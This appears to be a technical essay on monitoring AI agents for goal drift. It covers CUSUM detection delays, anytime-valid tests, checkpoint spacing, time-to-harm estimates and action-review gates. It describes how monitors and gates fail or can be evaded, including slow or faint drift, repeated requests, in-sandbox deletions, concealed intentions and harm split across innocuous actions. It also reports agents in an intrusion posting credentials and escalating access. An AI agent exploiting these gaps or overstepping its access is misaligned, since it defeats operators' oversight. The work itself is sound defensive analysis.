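Opening an outside file raises an agent's total, and about 19 ordinary steps cancel that increase. An agent that keeps to its task opens one outside file every 50 steps, so its total keeps returning to zero, while a drifted agent opens one every 10, so its total climbs.

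The reset at zero keeps earlier good behaviour from hiding later drift. Without it, 1,000 steps of normal work would lower the total to about −51, and a drifted agent would then need about 600 steps to bring it back to zero.

The threshold h depends on γ, the average number of steps between false alarms that the operator will accept. This γ is not the forgetting factor in He and colleagues' monitor. Setting h to ln γ is enough to meet the limit, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). If γ is 10,000, h is 9.21, and six outside files within 11 steps would set off the alarm. A company whose agents take 200,000 steps a day would then have about 20 false alarms to review each day. If γ is 1,000,000, it would have one about every five days.

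### The shortest possible delay

How quickly the total climbs depends on how much evidence each drifted step supplies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, measures this. It is the average score of a drifted step, so it is zero if drifted steps look exactly like normal ones, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the billing agent,

$$K = 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} = 0.0843.$$

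A total that has to reach ln γ and gains K per step needs about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{K}$$

steps to get there. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large γ, this is also the least that any rule can achieve, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, set out both results. Lorden's standard is the worst-case mean delay, which is the average delay when drift begins at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable history. For CUSUM, that means the total stands at zero when the drift begins. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same lower bound for a milder standard, which averages over the possible histories.

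The table applies the formula to signs of different strength, each of which appears in 2% of normal steps.

| Share of drifted steps with the sign | K | Delay at γ = 10,000 | Delay at γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.27 | 7 steps | 11 steps |
| 10% | 0.0843 | 109 steps | 164 steps |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,160 steps | 6,240 steps |

The formula is accurate only when γ is very large. Liang and colleagues give a more accurate version that subtracts a constant from ln γ before dividing. For a well-tuned CUSUM monitor, a standard approximation gives delays of about 63, 118 and 1,000 steps, where the simple formula gives 109, 164 and 4,160. The simple formula therefore overestimates the delay, especially when the signs are faint.

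By either calculation, making the false alarm limit a hundred times stricter adds only about 55 steps to the delay when the sign appears in 10% of drifted steps. If the sign appears in 3% of drifted steps instead of 10%, the delay at γ = 10,000 is 16 times as long by the closer estimate and 38 times as long by the simple formula. When the difference between drifted and normal behaviour is small, halving it roughly quadruples the delay. Better evidence will therefore usually speed up alarms more than tolerating more false alarms will. Adding a second, independent sign of the same strength doubles K and halves the delay.

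These delays are longer than many agents' entire runs. Runs averaged eight steps in He and colleagues' tests and had at most 25 in SafetyDrift. In such short runs, a sign that appears in 10% of drifted steps is nearly useless, and even one that appears in half of them would often come too late. If an agent takes 10 seconds per step, 109 steps take 18 minutes and 4,160 steps take more than 11 hours. The formula also gives an average, and the monitor will take twice as long in some runs, so an operator who compares the average delay with the time to harm will overestimate how often the alarm comes in time.

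### How close a real detector comes

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested the theory by trying to detect the point in an answer where a language model starts making things up. Hallucination differs from goal drift, but people can mark its onset, and human annotators had done so in 943 of 2,700 answers. The detectors read 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). Itkin estimated K at 3.5 per token, so at γ = 100 the shortest possible delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

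The fastest detector, a small neural network whose output fed a CUSUM total, raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after onset, counting only the 24% of hallucinating answers it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens for the detectors tested. The false alarm limit was also loose, because a typical answer has about 120 tokens and γ = 100 therefore allows roughly one false alarm per clean answer.

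Itkin traces most of the gap to the score. The network condenses 33 measurements into one number, which carries only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. At that rate the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens instead of 1.3. Making the network more or less confident does not help, because it rescales the scores and the threshold together.

A comparison between detectors also showed that improving the score reduced delay more than improving how the scores were added up. A detector with a simple linear score took 31 tokens to catch an onset. Using a nonlinear score saved 13 tokens, and adding up the scores with CUSUM saved another 4 or 5.

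### Steps that are not independent

The formula assumes that each step supplies independent evidence, but an agent's steps depend on one another. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that a deployed model's prompts, tool results and user feedback all depend on what happened before. Xie argues for using change-point alarms on such models, with methods that allow for this dependence.

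Dependence between actions can cause false alarms. Suppose the billing agent needs a settings file outside its module, gets an error and tries again five times. This is only one slightly unusual event, but CUSUM counts the six attempts as independent evidence, and the total reaches 9.66, above the threshold of 9.21.

To keep false alarms at the agreed rate, the operator has to raise the threshold or count each episode once, and either change lengthens the delay. If every five steps provide only as much evidence as one independent step, the 109-step delay grows to about 546 steps.

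The delay formula is difficult to correct for dependence between steps. In Itkin's experiment, scores stayed correlated over about 22 tokens. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, but the formula for independent steps predicted 5.9 and the usual correction for dependence predicted about 126. The correction assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation lasts, which was not true here. For an agent, measuring the delay on recorded runs is probably safer than calculating it.

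### Drift of an unknown kind

CUSUM also needs to know how a drifted agent behaves, and operators rarely do. Suppose they tune the monitor for drift that puts outside files in 10% of steps, but the actual drift puts them in only 3%. The average score of a drifted step is then

$$0.03 \times 1.609 - 0.97 \times 0.085 = -0.034.$$

The total now tends to fall even though the agent has drifted, so the monitor will raise an alarm only when several outside files happen to come close together, which is much the same way false alarms occur.

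*Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that in this situation the delay grows as a power of the false alarm limit instead of its logarithm, and corrects an earlier claim that the delay is infinite. For the billing agent, the delay is roughly 1,700 steps at γ = 10,000 and nearly 30,000 at γ = 1,000,000. Strict false alarm limits add little delay only if the monitor's model of drift is close enough to the actual drift for the total to rise.

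Tuning the monitor for the faintest drift that matters adds a fairly small delay if the drift turns out to be stronger. A monitor tuned for 3% drift takes about 1,000 steps to detect it. If the drift is actually 10%, the same monitor takes about 100 steps, compared with 63 for one tuned for 10%.

The generalised likelihood ratio version of CUSUM is a more general remedy. At every step it compares many possible strengths of drift and uses the one that best fits the recent record. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that for large γ its delay is about the same as if the designer had known the strength in advance. This holds only for the kinds of drift that the designer included. If the agent drifts by leaving out tests but opens no more outside files than before, K is zero for file openings, and no version of CUSUM can detect the drift from them.

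### Drift that grows gradually

The simple formula applies when behaviour changes all at once. For drift that grows, Liang and colleagues prove that the best monitor raises its alarm roughly when the evidence accumulated since onset reaches ln γ. Early steps add very little evidence because behaviour is still close to normal.

Suppose the share of steps with an outside file rises from 2% by a tenth of a percentage point per step, reaches 10% after 80 steps, and stays there. Those 80 steps supply about 2.6 of the 9.21 units needed, and the other 6.6 take another 79 steps with the share at 10%. The delay is about 159 steps instead of 109. If the share rises ten times more slowly, the delay is about 550 steps. Whether that is too late depends on how much harm the agent does before detection, as the purchasing example showed.

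Drift is harder to detect if the agent's behaviour later moves back towards normal. Liang and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the evidence per step fades slowly enough. It fails if the evidence per step fades in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps since onset. The total evidence then grows only like ln n, so each further unit of evidence takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before.

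### A baseline that moves

The monitor also needs a reliable estimate of normal behaviour. Agents legitimately change as they learn or take on new tasks, so a designer may have the monitor recalculate this estimate from a recent window of steps. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that such a monitor can detect a lasting change only until the window has filled with changed behaviour. After that, it raises alarms no more often than if the behaviour had never changed.

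A window of 200 steps would therefore give the monitor 200 steps to detect a rise in outside files from 2% to 10%, and the contrast shrinks as the window fills with steps from after the rise. That may be enough for a sign that takes 63 steps to detect, but not for one that takes 1,000. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem, because although its total keeps what it gained while the window was filling, drift that is slow enough adds almost nothing at any step.

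In simulations, Helm and colleagues found that an agent that abruptly began giving other agents useless answers set off repeated alarms, while one that did so gradually mostly stayed within the alarm limits. A fixed baseline did not adjust to slow changes, but it raised false alarms when the agents were only learning new facts.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. They prove this only for monitors that recalculate the baseline from recent behaviour. The conjecture is probably less discouraging for goal drift than for their setting, because a monitor that can also read the agent's assignment has some independent evidence about which changes are legitimate. The agents in their setting had no written goal to compare with their behaviour.

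A fixed baseline helps only if it contains no drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined long conversations in which performance declined from the first turn as the history grew, so even the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour had no stable period to use as a baseline. The study also tested a CUSUM detector on conversations without this background decline, using thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini. One version of the detector did not transfer to other models, and another, which needed no labelled answers, detected few of the drifting conversations.

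Learning a baseline also takes time. One monitor in the study could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first scheduled change came at turn 34. Its delay for that change was therefore at least six turns, no matter how obvious the change was.

### Tests that remain valid at every step

Many operators use a simpler method than CUSUM, repeating an ordinary statistical test each time new data arrive. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only when run once. In *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026), a monitor that repeated such a test after every observation raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

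Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. The usual kind, an e-process, tracks the stake of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the agent has drifted. If the agent has not drifted, the odds are fair and the stake should not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, however often the monitor checks it. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. In the billing example, each outside file multiplies the stake by 5 and each other step multiplies it by 0.918, so two outside files in quick succession at the start of a run bring it to nearly 25.

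This limit applies to a whole run, whereas γ is measured in steps between false alarms. For runs of 200 steps, a 5% chance per run corresponds to roughly one false alarm every 4,000 steps. The basic version of the test has no reset, so a long period of normal work shrinks the stake almost to zero, and later drift then takes longer to detect. Versions that restart the bet solve this. *What Changed?* (2026), which studies data streams in general, reports an anytime-valid test that raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes. The test's guarantee restarts after every alarm, so false alarms can add up over a monitor's lifetime.

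*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents. A second model scores each step, and the method uses past runs to estimate how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. It finds the highest value this ratio reached in each successful run and sets the alarm threshold at a level that few of those runs exceeded. Because the method compares whole runs, it allows for dependence between steps. But the operator needs at least 59 past successful runs to be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will raise an alarm.

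Across six data sets and three agents, the method caught more failing runs than the alternatives and controlled false alarms better. On one data set, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the text it would otherwise have generated.

A more elaborate test isn't necessarily faster. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed, calibrated threshold. On mathematics problems, the simpler monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, much earlier than E-valuator. These averages cover only the solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late can look slower than one that misses them.

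The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. With a false alarm rate near 30%, monitors using a specialised checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors using the monitored model's own confidence caught about half.

Neither study measures D for goal drift. Both predict whether a run will end badly, and measure time from the start of the run instead of from an onset. Yitao Li's experiment has a known onset, but the change is in the monitor. Companies often use one language model, called a judge, to score another's work, and the judge can change when its provider updates it. Li's method uses a fixed set of 200 items that people have already scored. It gives the judge one of them after every five ordinary items and runs an e-process on the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones.

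| Change in the judge | Median delay, in ordinary items |
|---|---|
| Large artificial drop in scores | 120 |
| Stricter scoring instructions | 370 |
| Switch to a newer model, with slightly higher scores | 498 |

As the formula predicts, fainter changes took longer to detect. The method raised false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams. A calibrated method related to CUSUM also kept false alarms low, but it detected the switch to the newer model in only 8% of runs.

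An operator who uses a language model as a judge therefore needs to monitor the judge too. If the judge becomes more lenient while the agent drifts, the agent's scores may not fall. Based on these figures, the operator might not detect the change in the judge for several hundred items.

### Checking at intervals

So far the monitor has read every step as it happened. If it reads the complete log at intervals, it can't raise an alarm until the next reading. With a reading every 50 steps, this adds at most 49 steps to the delay and about 25 on average. The monitor in the earlier example read the log every 5 minutes and took 1 minute to judge it. For an agent that takes 10 seconds per step and whose drift takes 109 steps to detect, that monitor would raise the alarm after 19 to 24 minutes, on average. If a person then needs 10 minutes to stop the agent, harm must be more than half an hour away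 for them to prevent it.

Reading only a sample of steps lengthens the delay much more. A monitor that reads one step in five needs about as many observed steps as before, so the delay of 109 steps becomes roughly 546. Yitao Li's results show a smaller effect. After the change to stricter instructions, the median delay was 430 items when the judge rescored a human-scored item after every 5 ordinary ones, 695 after every 10, and 830 after every 20. The streams ended 900 items after the change, which cut off the longest delays and probably made the sparser schedules look better than they were.

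### How far apart to place checkpoints

Some checks are too expensive to run at every step, such as a person comparing the agent's work with its assignment. Li and colleagues, whose proof about identical records appeared earlier, give a rule for spacing them. They divide the work into units, for example one cycle of editing, testing and retrying. Let p be the probability that a unit is correct, given that all the earlier ones were. The probability that L units in a row are all correct is then at least $p^L$. If the operator wants this to be at least τ, the largest permissible spacing is

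$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the spacing is 13 units, since 0.95¹³ is 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.488.

| p | τ | Units between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 |

The rule guarantees that a segment that starts out correct has at least probability τ of still being correct at the checkpoint. This guarantee is weak at τ = 0.5, since almost half of the segments could contain an error by then. It also requires p to hold throughout the run, whatever happened in earlier segments. The operator has to establish this by testing the agent on similar work, and a value of p measured on short tasks may be too high for the later parts of a long one.

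The rule does not ensure that the checkpoint will find the error. Li and colleagues separately assume that each checkpoint detects and corrects an existing error with probability at least q, and leaves correct work alone. If q is 0.99, the probability that at least one checkpoint leaves an error in place is at most 3.8% over 100 units, which need eight checkpoints, and at most about 31% over 1,000 units. If q is zero, the checkpoints do nothing, but the rule still gives the same spacing.

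Li and colleagues also calculate that with a single check after all 100 units, the probability that an error remains is at most 1%. This lower figure does not show that one check at the end is safer, because the 3.8% includes errors that a later checkpoint might repair.

The formula for L* does not include the time to harm or the response time. If each unit takes 2 minutes, 13 units take 26 minutes, and an agent that drifts just after a checkpoint can work for nearly that long before the next one. Harm at minute 12 would occur well before that check. The rule allows wider spacing as p rises, so the rare drifted run can go unchecked for longer. To prevent harm, the operator also has to keep the time between checkpoints, plus the time to complete the check and stop the agent, below H. No spacing is short enough to prevent harmful actions that take a single step, so Li and colleagues call for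 a separate check before any serious, irreversible action.

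## How fast harm arrives, and how holding an action buys time

A monitor that takes 20 minutes to detect goal drift is fast enough if the first irreversible harm is a day away, but not if it is 10 minutes away. For the same reason, engineers who design emergency shutdowns estimate the time to harm, H, before choosing equipment. Two industries have written this interval into their safety standards.

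### Process safety time

Process safety time is the interval from a failure to the hazardous event if the protection does not act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts that standard to process plants such as refineries. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for Siemens controllers, describes process safety time as the time for which the process can be "left to its own devices" without becoming dangerous. The manual's instructions to designers are to assume the longest possible response time and keep it shorter than the process safety time.

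*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, splits the interval at the trip point, the reading that sets off the automatic protection. Suppose a valve sticks on a vessel at 10 bar and the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute. The protection trips at 14 bar, and the vessel's design limit is 20 bar. The process safety time is therefore 10 minutes, with 4 before the trip and 6 left for the response. These correspond to D and the longest allowable R. Lowering the trip point to 12 bar would leave 8 minutes for the response, but ordinary pressure fluctuations would cause more false trips.

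A speaker on the podcast of Kenexis, a safety engineering firm, says the standard definition only partly helps in deciding how fast the equipment must respond. The speaker describes plans to add a separate term for this limit, "maximum equipment response time".

A common rule of thumb is that protection should finish within half of the time available. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, guidance on an engineering website, bases this on the uncertainty in the process safety time. The IEC definition contains no such fraction, and the Siemens manual requires only that the response be shorter than the whole interval. The time allowed also depends on when the count starts. Instrumentation Tools counts from the moment the safeguard has to act, which gives the vessel's protection 3 of its remaining 6 minutes. Counting from the failure would require everything to finish by minute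 5, leaving the protection only 1 minute.

If time is counted from onset, the rule for an agent would be D + R ≤ H/2. The first case in the earlier worked example would fail this rule despite its 4-minute margin, because detection and response took 16 of its 20 minutes and the rule allows only 10. Halving H protects against overestimating it by up to a factor of 2. That may be plenty for a pressure vessel, because engineers can calculate its physics, but an estimate for an agent could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

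Protection can also slow down with age. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic shutdown systems, Dearden mentions temperature probes and valves that gradually clog with dirt, and recommends a design that still meets the deadline after years of wear. A software monitor can fall behind for a different reason, when the agents it watches produce far more log entries than usual.

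### The car industry's version

Carmakers work with shorter time limits. ISO 26262, their standard for electronic safety, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). *FTTI* (2024) gives an example of 500 milliseconds for a car that accelerates when the driver has not asked it to. According to Texas Instruments, detection and reaction must both fit inside the interval. A check that takes 100 milliseconds to find that fault would therefore leave 400 to make the car safe.

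Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* matches terms between the two vocabularies and says it is unfortunate that the standards did not agree on one. The terms correspond only roughly.

| Interval | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm, H | Process safety time | Fault tolerant time interval |
| Detection delay, D | Diagnostic test interval | Fault detection time interval |
| D + R | Safety response time | Fault handling time interval |

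*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval among its parts but gives very little guidance on how. The interval is also hard to measure. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. With agents, the fault is often harder to date than the harm, because nobody can tell when the agent's goal changed, even if a system log records the resulting deletion to the second.

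An agent with permission to delete the only copy of a file could delete it in its first action after drift begins. The minimum time to harm is then a single step, however unlikely that deletion is, and no monitor that reads completed actions could detect the drift before the harm. A designer who wants a less extreme figure has to estimate how likely harm is by a given time.

### How fast a drifted agent does harm

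The time to harm depends on how often agents act, how many of them have drifted, and how often an action does damage that nobody can undo. Let a be the time between one agent's actions, N the number of drifted agents, s the share of their actions that are irreversible, and q the chance that an irreversible action does harm. Then

$$\text{average time to first harm} = \frac{a}{N\,s\,q}.$$

Suppose a drifted agent acts every 10 seconds, 1% of its actions are irreversible, and one in ten of those does harm. Each action then has a 0.001 chance of causing irreversible harm, so the first harm comes after 1,000 actions on average, or about 2.8 hours. With a thousand such agents acting at evenly staggered times, the first harm comes after 10 seconds on average.

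The averages understate the problem because harm can come at any action. The chance of harm within n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% after 10 actions and 5% after 51.

| Drifted agents | Average time to first harm | Chance of harm reaches 5% | Chance of harm reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 8.5 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 51 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

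If a monitor and operator together need 16 minutes to stop a drifted agent, the agent takes 96 actions in that time. The chance that at least one of those actions does irreversible harm is about 9%, even though such harm takes an average of 2.8 hours to occur. With a thousand drifted agents, at least one would almost certainly do irreversible harm within the 16 minutes.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that each action carries the same chance of harm whatever the agent and its copies have done before. Copies of one model could break this assumption by behaving alike. If a thousand agents with the same instructions always made the same choice at the same moment, the first harm would still take 2.8 hours on average, but it would happen a thousand times at once. Agents that share what they find could do harm sooner than independent ones. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026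 Hugging Face intrusion describes agents that posted credentials on an improvised message board and went from running code on one machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Risk also changes during a run. In SafetyDrift's data, an agent usually gained access to sensitive data several steps before it could leak any, so the chance of harm was low at first and higher later. Assuming a constant risk of 0.001 would overstate it just after onset and understate it once the agent had the access it needed.

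### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A trading failure at the US broker Knight Capital is a real example of this arithmetic. It involved ordinary software and no goal drift, but the program acted much faster than the people watching it. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued when Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

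Knight's order router filled customers' "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to the market. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. The function had originally used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter and had not retested the function.

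On 1 August the eighth server received flagged orders and sent child orders continuously. From 212 parent orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally ended up holding $3.5 billion of stock and owing $3.15 billion of stock it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff noticed fairly quickly that a large volume of positions was building up in one account at the market's opening. Their monitoring tool only displayed trades after execution, raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the viewer had to know them. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports under the heavy volume. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they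 passed $2 million in less than a second.

If that first sighting counts as the alarm, D was close to zero and nearly all of the 45 minutes was response time. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router, and its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

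There was also evidence before any harm occurred. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A monitor that recognised them would have given staff 89 minutes of warning before the market opened, but a faster display of completed trades would have saved very little.

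The SEC mainly criticised Knight for having no adequate check just before orders left the router. A control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the error, and another part of Knight's system had already registered that the parent orders were filled. Knight paid $12 million to settle, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

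### Harm that takes weeks

Other harm develops slowly enough for a periodic review to prevent the worst of it. Suppose a drifted agent wrongly alters a few customer records each day, and the company keeps daily backups for 30 days. For about a month, staff can restore every altered record. After that, every remaining backup contains the oldest errors, and the company may have no correct copy, so H is about 30 days. If staff review the agent's work weekly, recognise the errors and need 2 days to repair them, the margin is 30 − 7 − 2 = 21 days. Slow, careful reading of transcripts may be better here than a fast automatic check, because each altered record could look plausible by itself.

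Agents now do enough work in one assignment for slow harm to build up within it. METR tracks this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

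The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

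A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, and an agent may finish a week of human work in hours. But longer tasks generally need more actions. If each action after drift has a 0.001 chance of causing irreversible harm, an agent that drifts at the start of a 500-action run has a 39% chance of causing such harm before it finishes. Over 2,000 actions, the chance is 86%. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so the number of actions per run could grow quickly unless agents also learn to do the same work in fewer actions.

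One advantage of longer runs is that they can give the monitor more time to detect drift before harm occurs. A sign of drift that takes 109 steps to detect could give ample warning in a run of thousands of steps if the harm is slow, but it would come too late to prevent an irreversible action at step 20.

### Checking before the action

Fast harm is hard to prevent because the agent keeps acting while the monitor reads and the operator responds. A gate avoids this problem by holding an action until a program or person approves it. The action waits as long as the check takes, whether 3 seconds or 10 minutes, so it cannot cause harm before the decision is made.

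In the earlier example with harm at minute 12, the operator stopped the agent 4 minutes too late. If the harmful action had needed the operator's approval, it would still have been on hold at that point.

A gate can also use later evidence than a monitor can. In the payments example with instant release, the first sign of drift was the unwanted payment itself. A gate checks that payment before the bank sends it, so it can use evidence that only becomes good enough at the harmful step. A monitor needs good enough evidence at least one step earlier, to leave time to respond. The gate only has to determine whether this payment should go ahead, without working out what goal the agent is pursuing.

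### Which rules a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider worked out the limits of this method for computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. A policy is the set of runs that the rule allows. Writing P(σ) for "run σ is allowed", the policy must meet three conditions:

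1. The mechanism can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have made.
2. Once a partial run breaks the rule, nothing that follows can repair it: if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every forbidden run breaks the rule after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that a particular bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism needs to track only whether the program has read a file. It allows every action until the first read, and after that it stops the program only if the program tries to send a message.

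The second condition follows because the mechanism has no information about what will happen next. An agent might copy customer records to a public folder, intending to remove them a moment later. The run could end before the agent removes them, so a gate that enforces a ban on public copies has to block the copy.

A gate can't enforce some desirable rules. It can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. It also can't prevent drift by inaction, because when a trading agent fails to sell its old stocks, there is no action to refuse. Monitors that can insert their own actions can enforce some further rules, so a system with permission to sell the stocks itself could help.

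A deadline doesn't solve the problem if it refers to clock time. Schneider points out that a mechanism can stop a program but can't stop time from passing, so it can't enforce a rule like "sell by Friday". It can enforce "no more than 100 steps without a sale" by halting the agent at step 100, which satisfies the rule but leaves the stocks unsold. Basin and colleagues (2012) develop this point by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

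A gate can meet the three conditions and still fail. It must see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be out of the program's reach, since a program that can alter the check can get around it. The designer also has to list every way of performing the forbidden act. For example, a rule against sending data is of little use if an agent can put the data in a web address and request the page.

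When the real concern is too hard to check, designers can enforce a stricter rule. For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents leaks from that file, but it also blocks harmless messages, so an agent whose job is to read reports and e-mail summaries could not work under it.

### What checking costs

A 3-second check on each of 500 actions adds 25 minutes. If the agent takes 10 seconds per action, the run lasts 108 minutes instead of 83. If a person instead spent 2 minutes reviewing each action, the checks would add nearly 17 hours. Operators therefore usually hold only some actions for a check. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting low-risk everyday actions run freely while higher-risk ones stop for review.

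OpenAI's Codex has a review system that works this way. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits where it can write and what it can reach on the network, and it has to request approval for anything outside those limits. Until April 2026, users could either approve these requests themselves or give the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate model approves or denies each request before the action runs.

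They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

At that rate, a run of 500 actions would have about 36 reviews. At 3 seconds each, the reviews would add less than 2 minutes to the run, compared with 25 minutes if every action were reviewed.

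A gate's burden on users affects safety too, because people who find it tiresome remove it. Trębacz and colleagues report that users faced with constant requests switched to full access, approved commands they did not understand, or wrote rules that allowed whole classes of commands. A sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. A faster gate that makes some mistakes may therefore prevent more harm than a stricter one that people turn off.

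On synthetic test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which include unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions in three categories of attack. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses not serious.

If a gate catches 90.3% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, the average time to harm grows about tenfold. One drifted agent would take 29 hours to cause harm instead of 2.8, and a thousand would take 103 seconds instead of 10. This is a large improvement for one agent, but it still gives a person little time to deal with a thousand.

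Repeated attempts weaken the protection. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that Codex limits them by interrupting the agent after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer judged each attempt independently, an agent that made the same harmful request three times would have a 26% chance of getting it through at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because the reviewer would probably judge similar requests similarly, and Codex tells a denied agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround.

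### What gets past a gate

Codex's reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. If the billing agent is allowed to edit the folder that holds its customer records, it can delete them without review. The sandbox boundary separates actions by where they take effect, which is only loosely related to whether anyone can undo them. An operator who relies on this review to prevent irreversible harm has to keep irreplaceable data outside the sandbox or require approval for deletions inside it.

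The evidence also has to be available when the action arrives. The reviewer reads messages, tool calls, their results and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, and they do not claim the system protects against such a model. In the network alias case, an honest agent's request could also have the same text whether it went to the right service or the wrong one, so checking that text for longer would not help.

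Harm can also build up from actions that each look harmless. An agent could put one customer's address in each of 200 routine messages, and a gate that checked each message separately might approve them all. Each of Knight's child orders was also ordinary, and the error showed only in their number. A gate can catch this if it keeps a running total, much as Schneider's mechanism records that a file has been read. For example, it could refuse any message that would bring the total above 20 addresses. The first 20 would still get out, so the operator has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

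Despite these gaps, the reviewer might have helped considerably in the Hugging Face intrusion, which took place in a test environment that did not have it. In preliminary experiments on the agents' recorded runs, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

### Making harm slower or reversible

An operator can also lengthen H without judging any action, for example by delaying an action's effect. If the harm at minute 12 is an e-mail, and the mail server holds outgoing messages for 5 minutes, H becomes 17 minutes and the margin rises from −4 minutes to 1. Unlike a gate, a delay lets the message go unless someone stops it, so it works only if a monitor raises an alarm in time. The delay barely slows the agent when its next step doesn't depend on a reply.

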